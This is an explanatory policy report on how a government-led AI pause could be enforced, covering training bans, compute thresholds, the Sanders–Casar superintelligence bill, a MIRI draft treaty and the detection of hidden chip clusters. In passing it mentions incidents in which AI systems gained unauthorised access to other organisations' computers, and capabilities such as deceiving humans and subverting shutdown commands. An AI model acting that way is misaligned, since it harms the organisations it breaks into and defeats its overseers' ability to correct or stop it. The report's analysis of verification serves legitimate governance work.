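# Policing a government-led AI pause: training bans, permitted inference, and exemptions for classified research

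## What a pause has to separate: training, inference and research

A pause on AI development is a temporary halt, imposed by law, to some or all of the work that produces more advanced AI systems. Some proposals would forbid training, the computation that creates or alters a model, while others would forbid the use of existing models. A few go further and would forbid certain research, including experiments small enough to run on a handful of chips. The leading companies do all three, often on the same machines, so a government that wants to stop one activity and allow another has to distinguish between them in law and find a way to check compliance.

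The question became practical in 2026. In June a White House directive led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to switch off two new models for all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had suspended parts of their training. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would halt advanced AI development but faces long odds in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

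### How developers make and run a model

The models at issue are neural networks. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training is computation that changes those numbers. Inference is running the model with the numbers fixed, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two broad stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge, which post-training adapts to particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, developers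 train the model further on a chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task repeatedly, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the weights.

Developers continue to fine-tune models after release to correct faults and keep them up to date, because repeating all of pre-training would cost far more. A strict ban on training would therefore also stop this routine maintenance, unless the drafters exempted it.

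RL also blurs the boundary between training and inference. The model has to produce many attempts before the algorithm can update it, and producing them is inference. Denain and Wu, writing for the institute Epoch AI, describe RL as inference-heavy for this reason in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). A chip in the middle of an RL run may be doing much the same thing as a chip that serves customers, and the difference is in how the output is used.

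A model's ordinary outputs can also be used for training. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way, and researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can spread a permitted model's abilities to developers who have no permission to train, though it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a better model to copy.

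A model's abilities can improve even if its weights stay fixed. Reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, do better with more computing power during use. Developers can also surround a model with software that lets it plan, browse the web and operate a computer. This turns it into an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training and to extra computation during use. Some of that progress could continue under a complete ban on training.

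### Where the research happens

The final training run for a released model accounts for a small part of a developer's spending on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 and 22.6 percent for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas, and models that were never released. These estimates measure spending, have wide margins of error and cover only three companies, but they suggest that a rule covering only the final run would leave most of the surrounding activity untouched.

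That activity includes algorithm design, evaluation and safety research. Algorithm design may need little more than a researcher and a text editor until there is an idea to test. In evaluation, staff run a model to see what it can do, and developers alternate between tests and further post-training until the model meets its specification. Most advocates of a pause want safety research to continue. The practical difficulty is that customer service, capability research and safety research all use the same chips, as the economist Li Gan sets out in a formal model of a pause, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

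The best available figure for how much computing a useful experiment needs comes from Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which reports an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of those innovations using less computing capacity than eight H100s, the industry's standard Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations show their full benefit only at scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier will eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

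AI agents make research even harder to separate from inference. An agent that writes code for a new training method is, computationally, only running inference. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect. Agents are easy to copy and harder to find than human experts, who may number only in the tens of thousands. But closely monitoring software raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people.

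A limit on the size of training runs is a weaker measure than the word "pause" implies. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) states that AI could still improve under a cap below the amounts of computation now in common use, because better data and algorithms get more from the same computation. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore limits research as well as training. This report uses "restricted research" to mean research that a pause forbids or licenses even when it involves no large training run. Such research is much harder to define than a large training run.

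### Two ways to divide the work

A government that does not want to stop everything has two main options. It can ban training and allow inference, so that no new models appear but existing ones keep running. Or it can ban the use of a model and allow training to continue.

A training ban is attractive because it would let people keep using existing AI systems. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI systems, and businesses have built them into products that would fail without them. When Casar presented the bill, he promised that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). AI companies would also keep some income. Under the kind of halt that Scher examines, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up frontier capabilities research but could keep serving their existing models.

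A use ban suits a different emergency, in which one model turns out to be dangerous. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off within hours, and the government doesn't need to understand how it was trained. Training continues, so neither the company nor its home country gives up its competitive position. The burden falls on users. After the June directive, Bloomberg Government reported frustration among technology and security firms, while frontier models were changing how companies find and fix software flaws.

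Use bans have a serious weakness when copies of a model are in circulation. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that running one copy takes relatively little computing power. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can do so in secret. They add that a model can do harm while only its developer's staff have access to it, perhaps more easily, since it may be close to private code and its own weights. A ban on public release would not cover that internal use.

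Gan's model offers a compact way to compare the options. It expresses the risk of catastrophe at any moment as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the most advanced model, h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, k(F) is the danger that comes with each further unit of capability, dF/dt is the speed at which capability grows, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If a training ban really does freeze capability, dF/dt falls to zero and the second term disappears. The danger from existing models remains, and it declines only as safety research adds to S. A use ban works on h(F) and leaves the danger of building something stronger where it was. Gan assumes that the two sources contribute equally when development runs at full speed. Nobody has measured the proportion, and much of the disagreement over which activity to stop comes down to differing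 guesses about it.

### Why proposals regulate chips

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating computing power, or "compute", because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are information that people can copy at almost no cost. Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and heavy cooling. Whoever holds a chip can deny others its use, and officials can count chips and look up their speed. Very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan alone produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designs account for more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon designs for much of the rest.

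Rules of this kind depend on a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*.

The H100-equivalent measures a stock of chips, not a quantity of work. To calculate it, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The speeds come from published specifications, and real performance can differ.

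An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the precision common in training. At 30 percent of that peak, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 39 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Eight chips at the same efficiency need about five days to complete 10^21 FLOP, roughly the size of the small experiments in Scher's account.

The argument from concentration is stronger for making chips than for using them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers probably had less than half of those still working. A regulator who watched only those five would probably miss most of the world's AI chips, and still would not know how the five were using theirs. OpenAI, for example, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents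 at that date and split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

A statutory threshold can also become obsolete through more efficient algorithms, distillation or more computation during inference, as LawAI, a legal research institute, warned in comments on a draft policy report for California.

### Four steps of policing

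To enforce any pause, lawmakers have to define the forbidden act, and someone has to detect violations, attribute them to a person, company or state, and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) discuss similar steps in their plan for a global "Compute Pause Button", under the headings of governance, enforcement and verification (the methods one party uses to check that another is keeping a rule).

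The more broadly a pause defines banned work, the harder violations are to detect. "No training run above 10^26 FLOP" is a clear rule that inspectors could in principle check by measurement, but it misses small experiments. A ban on research that advances frontier capabilities covers them, but it invites constant disputes about which experiments qualify. Detection also depends on whether the authorities know where to look. An established company can declare its sites and admit auditors, but the authorities first have to find a secret state project or an academic with a few chips.

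An inspector who reaches the right data centre may still not know who is responsible for the computing done there. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, so the owner of a building may not know what its tenant is computing, and the tenant may be acting for somebody else. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. That reduction depends on people believing that the authorities will catch and punish them.

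### One state or several

In a domestic pause, a government can license companies, search their premises, prosecute their executives and station its own staff on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Its powers are weakest against its own agencies. A statute that binds private developers may leave military and intelligence laboratories free to continue, either because it does not mention them or because it exempts national security work.

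In an international pause, states police each other, with no court or police force above them. Government laboratories become the main worry, since rivals will want to know what happens inside them and the governments that run them will want to keep it secret. Technology might ease this conflict, for example with chips that report on their own activity without revealing anything else. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus that this can work between states. Expert views ranged from expecting it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to considering it impossible.

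Time also matters more between states, because a finding of cheating deters nobody unless the injured side can still respond. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a country six months ahead of its rival stops alone, and the rival needs 12 months to catch up because most of its progress had come from the leader's discoveries. If both countries stop, each is safer, but chips keep accumulating during the pause and a cheat could use them. By month 24, the follower would need only 5.74 months to catch up. At Gan's assumed monitoring costs, both sides gain from the agreement until month 18.9; halving those costs extends this to month 31.8. These dates depend on assumed inputs and have no value as forecasts, but the mechanism is more general. As chips accumulate, a cheat needs less time to catch up, so inspections that are adequate in the first year of a pause may be too slow in the third.

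## A US bill that would stop training but leave released models running

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Senator Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Representative Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The ban covers artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors define as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The pause covers "advanced AI", a much wider class that includes models already on sale. It would stop companies from training such models but let them keep running those they have released.

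The details of the pause come from press accounts. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the fullest description of the clause in the House bill. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports on the bill and the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The sponsors' one-page summary and press release explain the purpose of the pause but omit the threshold and the list of forbidden acts.

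### The pause clause

The pause would apply to any system whose training took at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. A limit stated only in FLOP would miss any part of the training that developers did in integer arithmetic. The largest runs of 2025 probably used at least ten times the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights it published in July 2024, so the clause would also cover models more than two years old.

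The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. A fixed threshold would allow more capable models as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a permitted run of 9 × 10^24 operations two years into the pause would achieve as much as a run of about 8 × 10^25 at the start. To hold capability steady, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to roughly 10^24 by then. The Standard reports no criterion for the adjustment, and a secretary who thought the pause too strict might want to raise the threshold instead.

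During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would start immediately and end when the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules. Neither press account mentions a final date. Government departments nearly always have vacancies, so somebody would have to decide what "fully staffed" means. A president who opposed the pause could fill the department's senior posts quickly and issue lenient rules, but one who left those posts empty out of hostility to the department could prolong it.

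Even a willing administration would need time to set up a department of AI. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in November 2002, took over most of its staff from 22 existing agencies within about four months. A department of AI would have to recruit many of its specialists from scratch, in competition with the companies it would regulate. Federal rules also commonly take a year or more to write, so the pause would probably last well over a year.

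A licensing system would then require any company that built or sold advanced AI to get a charter from the department, according to Stan. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The prohibition takes effect immediately, but the specialist body meant to enforce it reaches full strength only as the pause ends. Unless the bill gives another agency interim powers, federal prosecutors and the FBI would have to police the pause with whatever expertise they already had. That might be enough for a large company with lawyers, known premises and assets to lose, but it would do little to stop a small group using rented chips.

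### Applying the pause to particular acts

If a company learns that its released model helps users write malicious software, training the model to refuse would be a forbidden modification unless the bill makes an exception for repairs. No such exception appears in the press accounts. The company could still add a separate filter to block dangerous requests, or withdraw the model.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summary of 3 September). Removing a capability usually requires further training. A department order would presumably override the training ban, but the department would not exist in the first months to issue one. An exception for safety work would solve this problem, but developers use the same methods to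 make a model safer and to make it more capable, so an official would have to compare the model's abilities before and after each patch.

The ban seems to cover any fine-tune by a customer, however small, such as when a hospital uses a few hours of chip time to adapt a released model to its radiology reports. The threshold depends on the computation behind the whole system, which the original developer has already pushed past 10^25. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can comply by closing its fine-tuning service. But anyone who has downloaded the weights of Llama 3.1 can fine-tune them in private, so the ban would apply to a very large number of people whom the authorities had no practical way to watch.

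A harder case is a new agent built around an unchanged released model, where the developer adds software but trains nothing. The agent is lawful if "system" in the bill means only the trained model, but if the word also covers the surrounding software, the agent is an unreleased system and nobody may deploy it. The broader reading would affect ordinary software companies across the economy, and it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. The drawback of the narrower reading is that developers could keep extending what released models can do throughout the pause.

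The pause would not stop a company from doing many training runs of 9 × 10^24 operations, because each is below the threshold. Disputes would begin when a company combined runs. If it fine-tuned a model from one such run with another 2 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, and the legality of the fine-tuning would depend on whether the original run counted. Distillation raises the same difficulty, because a student model might need only 10^23 operations of its own even if its teacher were far above the threshold. The press accounts describe no rule for such cases. Measurement would also be difficult. On the same chips, an unlawful run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations would take only about a fifth longer than a lawful run of 9 × 10^24, so an inspector would need the developer's records to tell them apart.

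The pause would also apply to models that were finished but unreleased when it began, so a company could not offer them to customers. The bill's definition of deployment determines whether the company's engineers could use these models to write code or design experiments. For a company that relies on AI in its own research, this might matter more than the ban on sales.

### Defining a ban by outcome

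The permanent ban is based on what a system can do and has no compute threshold. The sponsors have already revised the test once. On 3 September they proposed to cover AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", including any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their press release introducing the bill, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A critic could argue that existing chatbots already match people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording leaves room for more capable systems than the earlier version did.

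A ban based on capability targets the danger directly. Developers could not escape it by using a more efficient algorithm or splitting a training run, as they might with a compute threshold. But developers discover a model's capabilities by testing it, usually after training. A company cannot know for certain before a run what capabilities will emerge, and two competent evaluators might disagree about the finished system. Applying the phrase "most domains" requires a list of domains, and "human" could mean an average adult or the best specialist in each field. The test of whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity is even harder to apply, because no one can run the decisive experiment.

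The bill also prohibits systems with what the sponsors call "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar adds the ability to develop new AI in place of people. These criteria are more useful to a regulator than the definition of superintelligence because evaluators can test for them before a system reaches that level. They could also cover much less capable systems. Many models can write a deceptive message if a user asks for one, so the department would have to decide how skilled or independent deception must be to count as a precursor.

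Some released models may therefore be less protected than the pause clause implies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* lists the incidents that Sanders's office cites in support of the bill, in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The sponsors give unauthorised cyberattacks as an example of a capability the department should remove. If a released model had that capability, the pause would allow it to keep running, but another part of the bill might require its developer to alter it or switch it off.

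### Whether the government is bound

The sponsors' documents provide that "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. They do not mention federal agencies, the armed forces or contractors. This omission does not amount to an exemption, and nothing the sponsors have published suggests that they meant to create one, but it is unclear whether courts would read "no person or entity" to cover all of these groups.

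In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a presumption that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government unless the context shows otherwise. "Entity" is broader and might well include an agency. The bill's definitions would matter more than either term in a summary. The sponsors use the phrase for the permanent ban, so the wording of the pause could differ.

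Contractors have a weaker claim to immunity than agencies do. A company that trains a model for the Pentagon is a person or entity in the ordinary sense, and a government contract does not by itself permit what a criminal statute forbids. If a court held that agencies were free to train, an agency with its own supercomputers and researchers could continue. But a pause that bound private companies would still cut off much of the military's supply, because they develop most frontier models.

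Enforcing the bill against an agency would differ from enforcing it against a company. The Justice Department does not prosecute other federal departments, and the president supervises both sides of such a dispute. Congress could make the agencies' duty to comply more credible by naming the agencies covered and giving an inspector general or a congressional committee access to classified projects. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but US law allows the government to build those weapons while forbidding private citizens to do so. If Congress wanted the AI training ban to cover the government as well, it would be wise to say so in the bill.

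### Inspection and punishment

The department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and inspect powerful models before release. It could order a developer to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These inspections can catch a dangerous product but not an undeclared training run. To find such a run, officials would need access to data centres and to the records of the cloud companies that rent out chips.

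Company decision-makers and individuals acting on their own who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Recklessness in criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a defendant intended to build a forbidden system. Others could be banned from the AI industry for ten years, according to The Standard. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

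For companies, the sponsors propose what they call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. This penalty may be too severe for most offences. Dissolving a major AI developer would cut off the customers whose access the sponsors have promised to protect, so a government might hesitate to do it over one unauthorised fine-tune. Withdrawing a company's authority to develop new systems while leaving its old ones in service would be easier to carry out, and executives would be more likely to believe the threat.

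### Constitutional limits

Congress can regulate an industry that operates across state lines, and it already requires licences for reactors and approval for new drugs. AI raises an additional problem because developers write code and publish research, and the First Amendment can protect both as speech.

The main precedents concern encryption and copyright. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected expression. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked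 DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed.

A ban on large training runs looks more like the order in *Corley*, because it restricts an industrial process and leaves people free to discuss it. Courts would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), under which the government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must restrict no more speech than necessary. The government would have a weaker case for restricting a small experiment than a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. If courts treated releasing a model as expression, they might also require the department to decide licence applications promptly and allow quick judicial review, as the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

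A ban on publishing an algorithm would face much stronger objections. The Supreme Court is deeply suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, and in 1971 it refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The nearest precedent for the government is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a district judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on it.

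Officials cannot avoid the problem by classifying private AI research, because Executive Order 13526, which governs ordinary classification, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons design is an exception, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about it even if a private citizen works it out alone. Congress could write a similar law for dangerous AI methods, but it would have to define them narrowly and defend the law against the challenge that *The Progressive* left unresolved. The Sanders–Casar bill, as its sponsors and the press describe it, restricts systems and does not classify ideas, so it would be easier to defend in court.

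Criminal defendants could also argue that the law is too vague. Due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. A limit of 10^25 operations gives reasonably clear notice once the rules for counting are settled, but "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" is much less clear, so the department would need to publish tests that developers could apply in advance. Inspections raise Fourth Amendment questions too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries, including firearms dealing and mining, as so closely regulated that officials could inspect them without a warrant under special rules. Inspectors might therefore need a warrant to enter a data centre without consent, or at least a procedure that let the owner object before a neutral judge.

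### The argument over stopping alone

Critics of the bill worry most about competition. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The White House also treats AI as a race with China. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He has separately urged the United States and China to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal.

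The sponsors reply that companies should not set the limits themselves. Casar told reporters that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on each firm's own tolerance for risk. Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. In early September his office claimed that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises to pause. That was an overstatement, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both suspended some training in August, though neither had accepted a rule that outsiders could enforce. The bill's backers include an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Los Angeles Times.

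The sponsors' answer to the objection about China is diplomacy. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, and would make export controls part of the effort to stop superintelligence abroad. But the domestic pause would begin before any agreement existed. Staffing the department and writing its rules could easily take a year, long enough for the rival in Gan's scenario to catch up. The objection is weaker if American discoveries drive the rival's progress, or if export controls keep the rival short of chips. It also assumes that reaching superintelligence first would be safe, which the sponsors deny.

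### A moratorium on buildings

Sanders had already proposed a restriction that would be much easier to police. On 25 March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed S. 4214, the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation and explicitly lifted the moratorium. The conditions for lifting it go well beyond safety. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* lists protection against higher electricity bills, environmental harm and job losses, as well as union labour on construction sites.

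Inspectors can enforce this rule without knowing what a computer is calculating. A new data centre requires land and permits, and much of the building work is visible from a public road or a satellite. Upgrades are harder to see, because a company can replace old chips inside an existing building. To detect them, officials would have to rely on power use, delivery records or a visit.

A moratorium on building data centres is simple but imprecise, because it restricts both future training and future inference and stops neither in the data centres that already exist. Its lower limit is also lenient by the standard of the later bill. If each H100 and its share of cooling and other equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 of them. At 30 percent efficiency, they would complete 10^25 operations in about four weeks.

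The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. Many voters seem to want restrictions anyway. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in the November 2026 midterms, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters' main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, which have little to do with superintelligence.

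### After the midterm elections

Landes also reports that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in those elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, responded that a pause, industry regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Neither chamber had voted on the superintelligence bill by then. The House version was with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version was with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

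Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so unless these pass before early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic committee chairs could then give a new version the hearings that a Republican Congress was unlikely to grant. But President Trump, who opposes a pause, could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

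## A draft treaty with training limits, chip inspections and a list of restricted research

The Sanders–Casar bill would stop American developers and leave diplomacy with other countries for later. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would bind other countries from the start. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that has warned for years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models. The researchers concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, and they describe most of their numbers as guesses. But the text is detailed enough to test against hard cases, and it restricts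 research directly, which the US bill does not.

### Limits on training

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the US bill. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal. The drafters set the limit below current practice because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms would let developers build increasingly capable models under the limit.

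The treaty sets a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP per training run, for further training of models that exist when it takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public. The drafters accept that no inspector could stop people from running those models, so they try only to prevent large modifications. This makes the treaty more lenient than the US bill on everyday maintenance. A hospital could fine-tune a released model on its radiology reports, and a developer could train one to refuse dangerous requests. However, the limits apply to a single "training run", and the text has no rule for adding up successive runs, so the counting disputes that threaten the US bill would arise here too.

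Training runs above 10^22 FLOP but below the ban threshold are monitored. The developer must report such a run in advance, submit the training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors can demand copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission.

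The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a less strict version of the treaty. Its Article IV lets a training run go ahead if the inspecting body does not respond within 30 days, and the body keeps the details of lawful runs confidential. In the fuller draft, a run cannot go ahead if the body does not respond, and both governments receive the details. This makes an overworked inspectorate less likely to let a dangerous run through by default, but it also lets each government veto the other's medium-sized projects and see its companies' plans in detail.

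### Registering the chips

To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would require every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

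A new Coalition Technical Body would keep the register, run the inspections and propose changes to the rules. It would answer to an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could immediately change the training thresholds, the size of a registrable cluster or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

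At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, power readings, limits on communication between chips and other measures to confirm that nobody was running forbidden training. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

The drafters have already had to revise the definition of a registrable cluster. It originally measured only processing speed, which left a gap for small clusters that work together over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) added a test based on memory, so a cluster now counts if either its combined speed or its combined memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Such definitions would be hard to revise this quickly if they were in a treaty's main text, which is a good argument for leaving them to a technical body.

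### Finding clusters that nobody has declared

A register covers only the chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of any such treaty into three problems: stopping declared chips from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips enter the register, and finding existing chips outside it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two to remain manageable even if the treaty has to cover ever smaller clusters, because inspectors would monitor declared chips individually and only a few factories can make new chips. This is optimistic about declared chips, since the technology for monitoring them is immature. But hidden clusters are the harder problem, because smaller clusters are less conspicuous.

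The two researchers, from the Existential Risk Observatory, estimate that outsiders can detect most clusters above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to conceal them. They base this on electricity use and cooling. At about one kilowatt per chip, 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and give off as much heat. Removing that heat takes cooling towers or large water chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a site stands out from above. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

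A small test supports this reasoning. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to show where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. The limit also depends on power, so a site with more efficient chips could do more computing before it became conspicuous.

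Concealment makes the estimate much less reassuring. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but on the order of a million might still be unaccounted for, which is enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. MIRI's drafters separately estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

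A hidden cluster matters more the longer it can run. The table assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training runs at 40 percent of that speed.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
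| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

MIRI assumes lower-precision arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, which shortens all these times by about 60 percent. Under either set of assumptions, the 16-chip registration limit fits the training limits well, because an unregistered cluster of that size would need years to reach 10^24 FLOP and decades to reach the 10^25 in the US bill.

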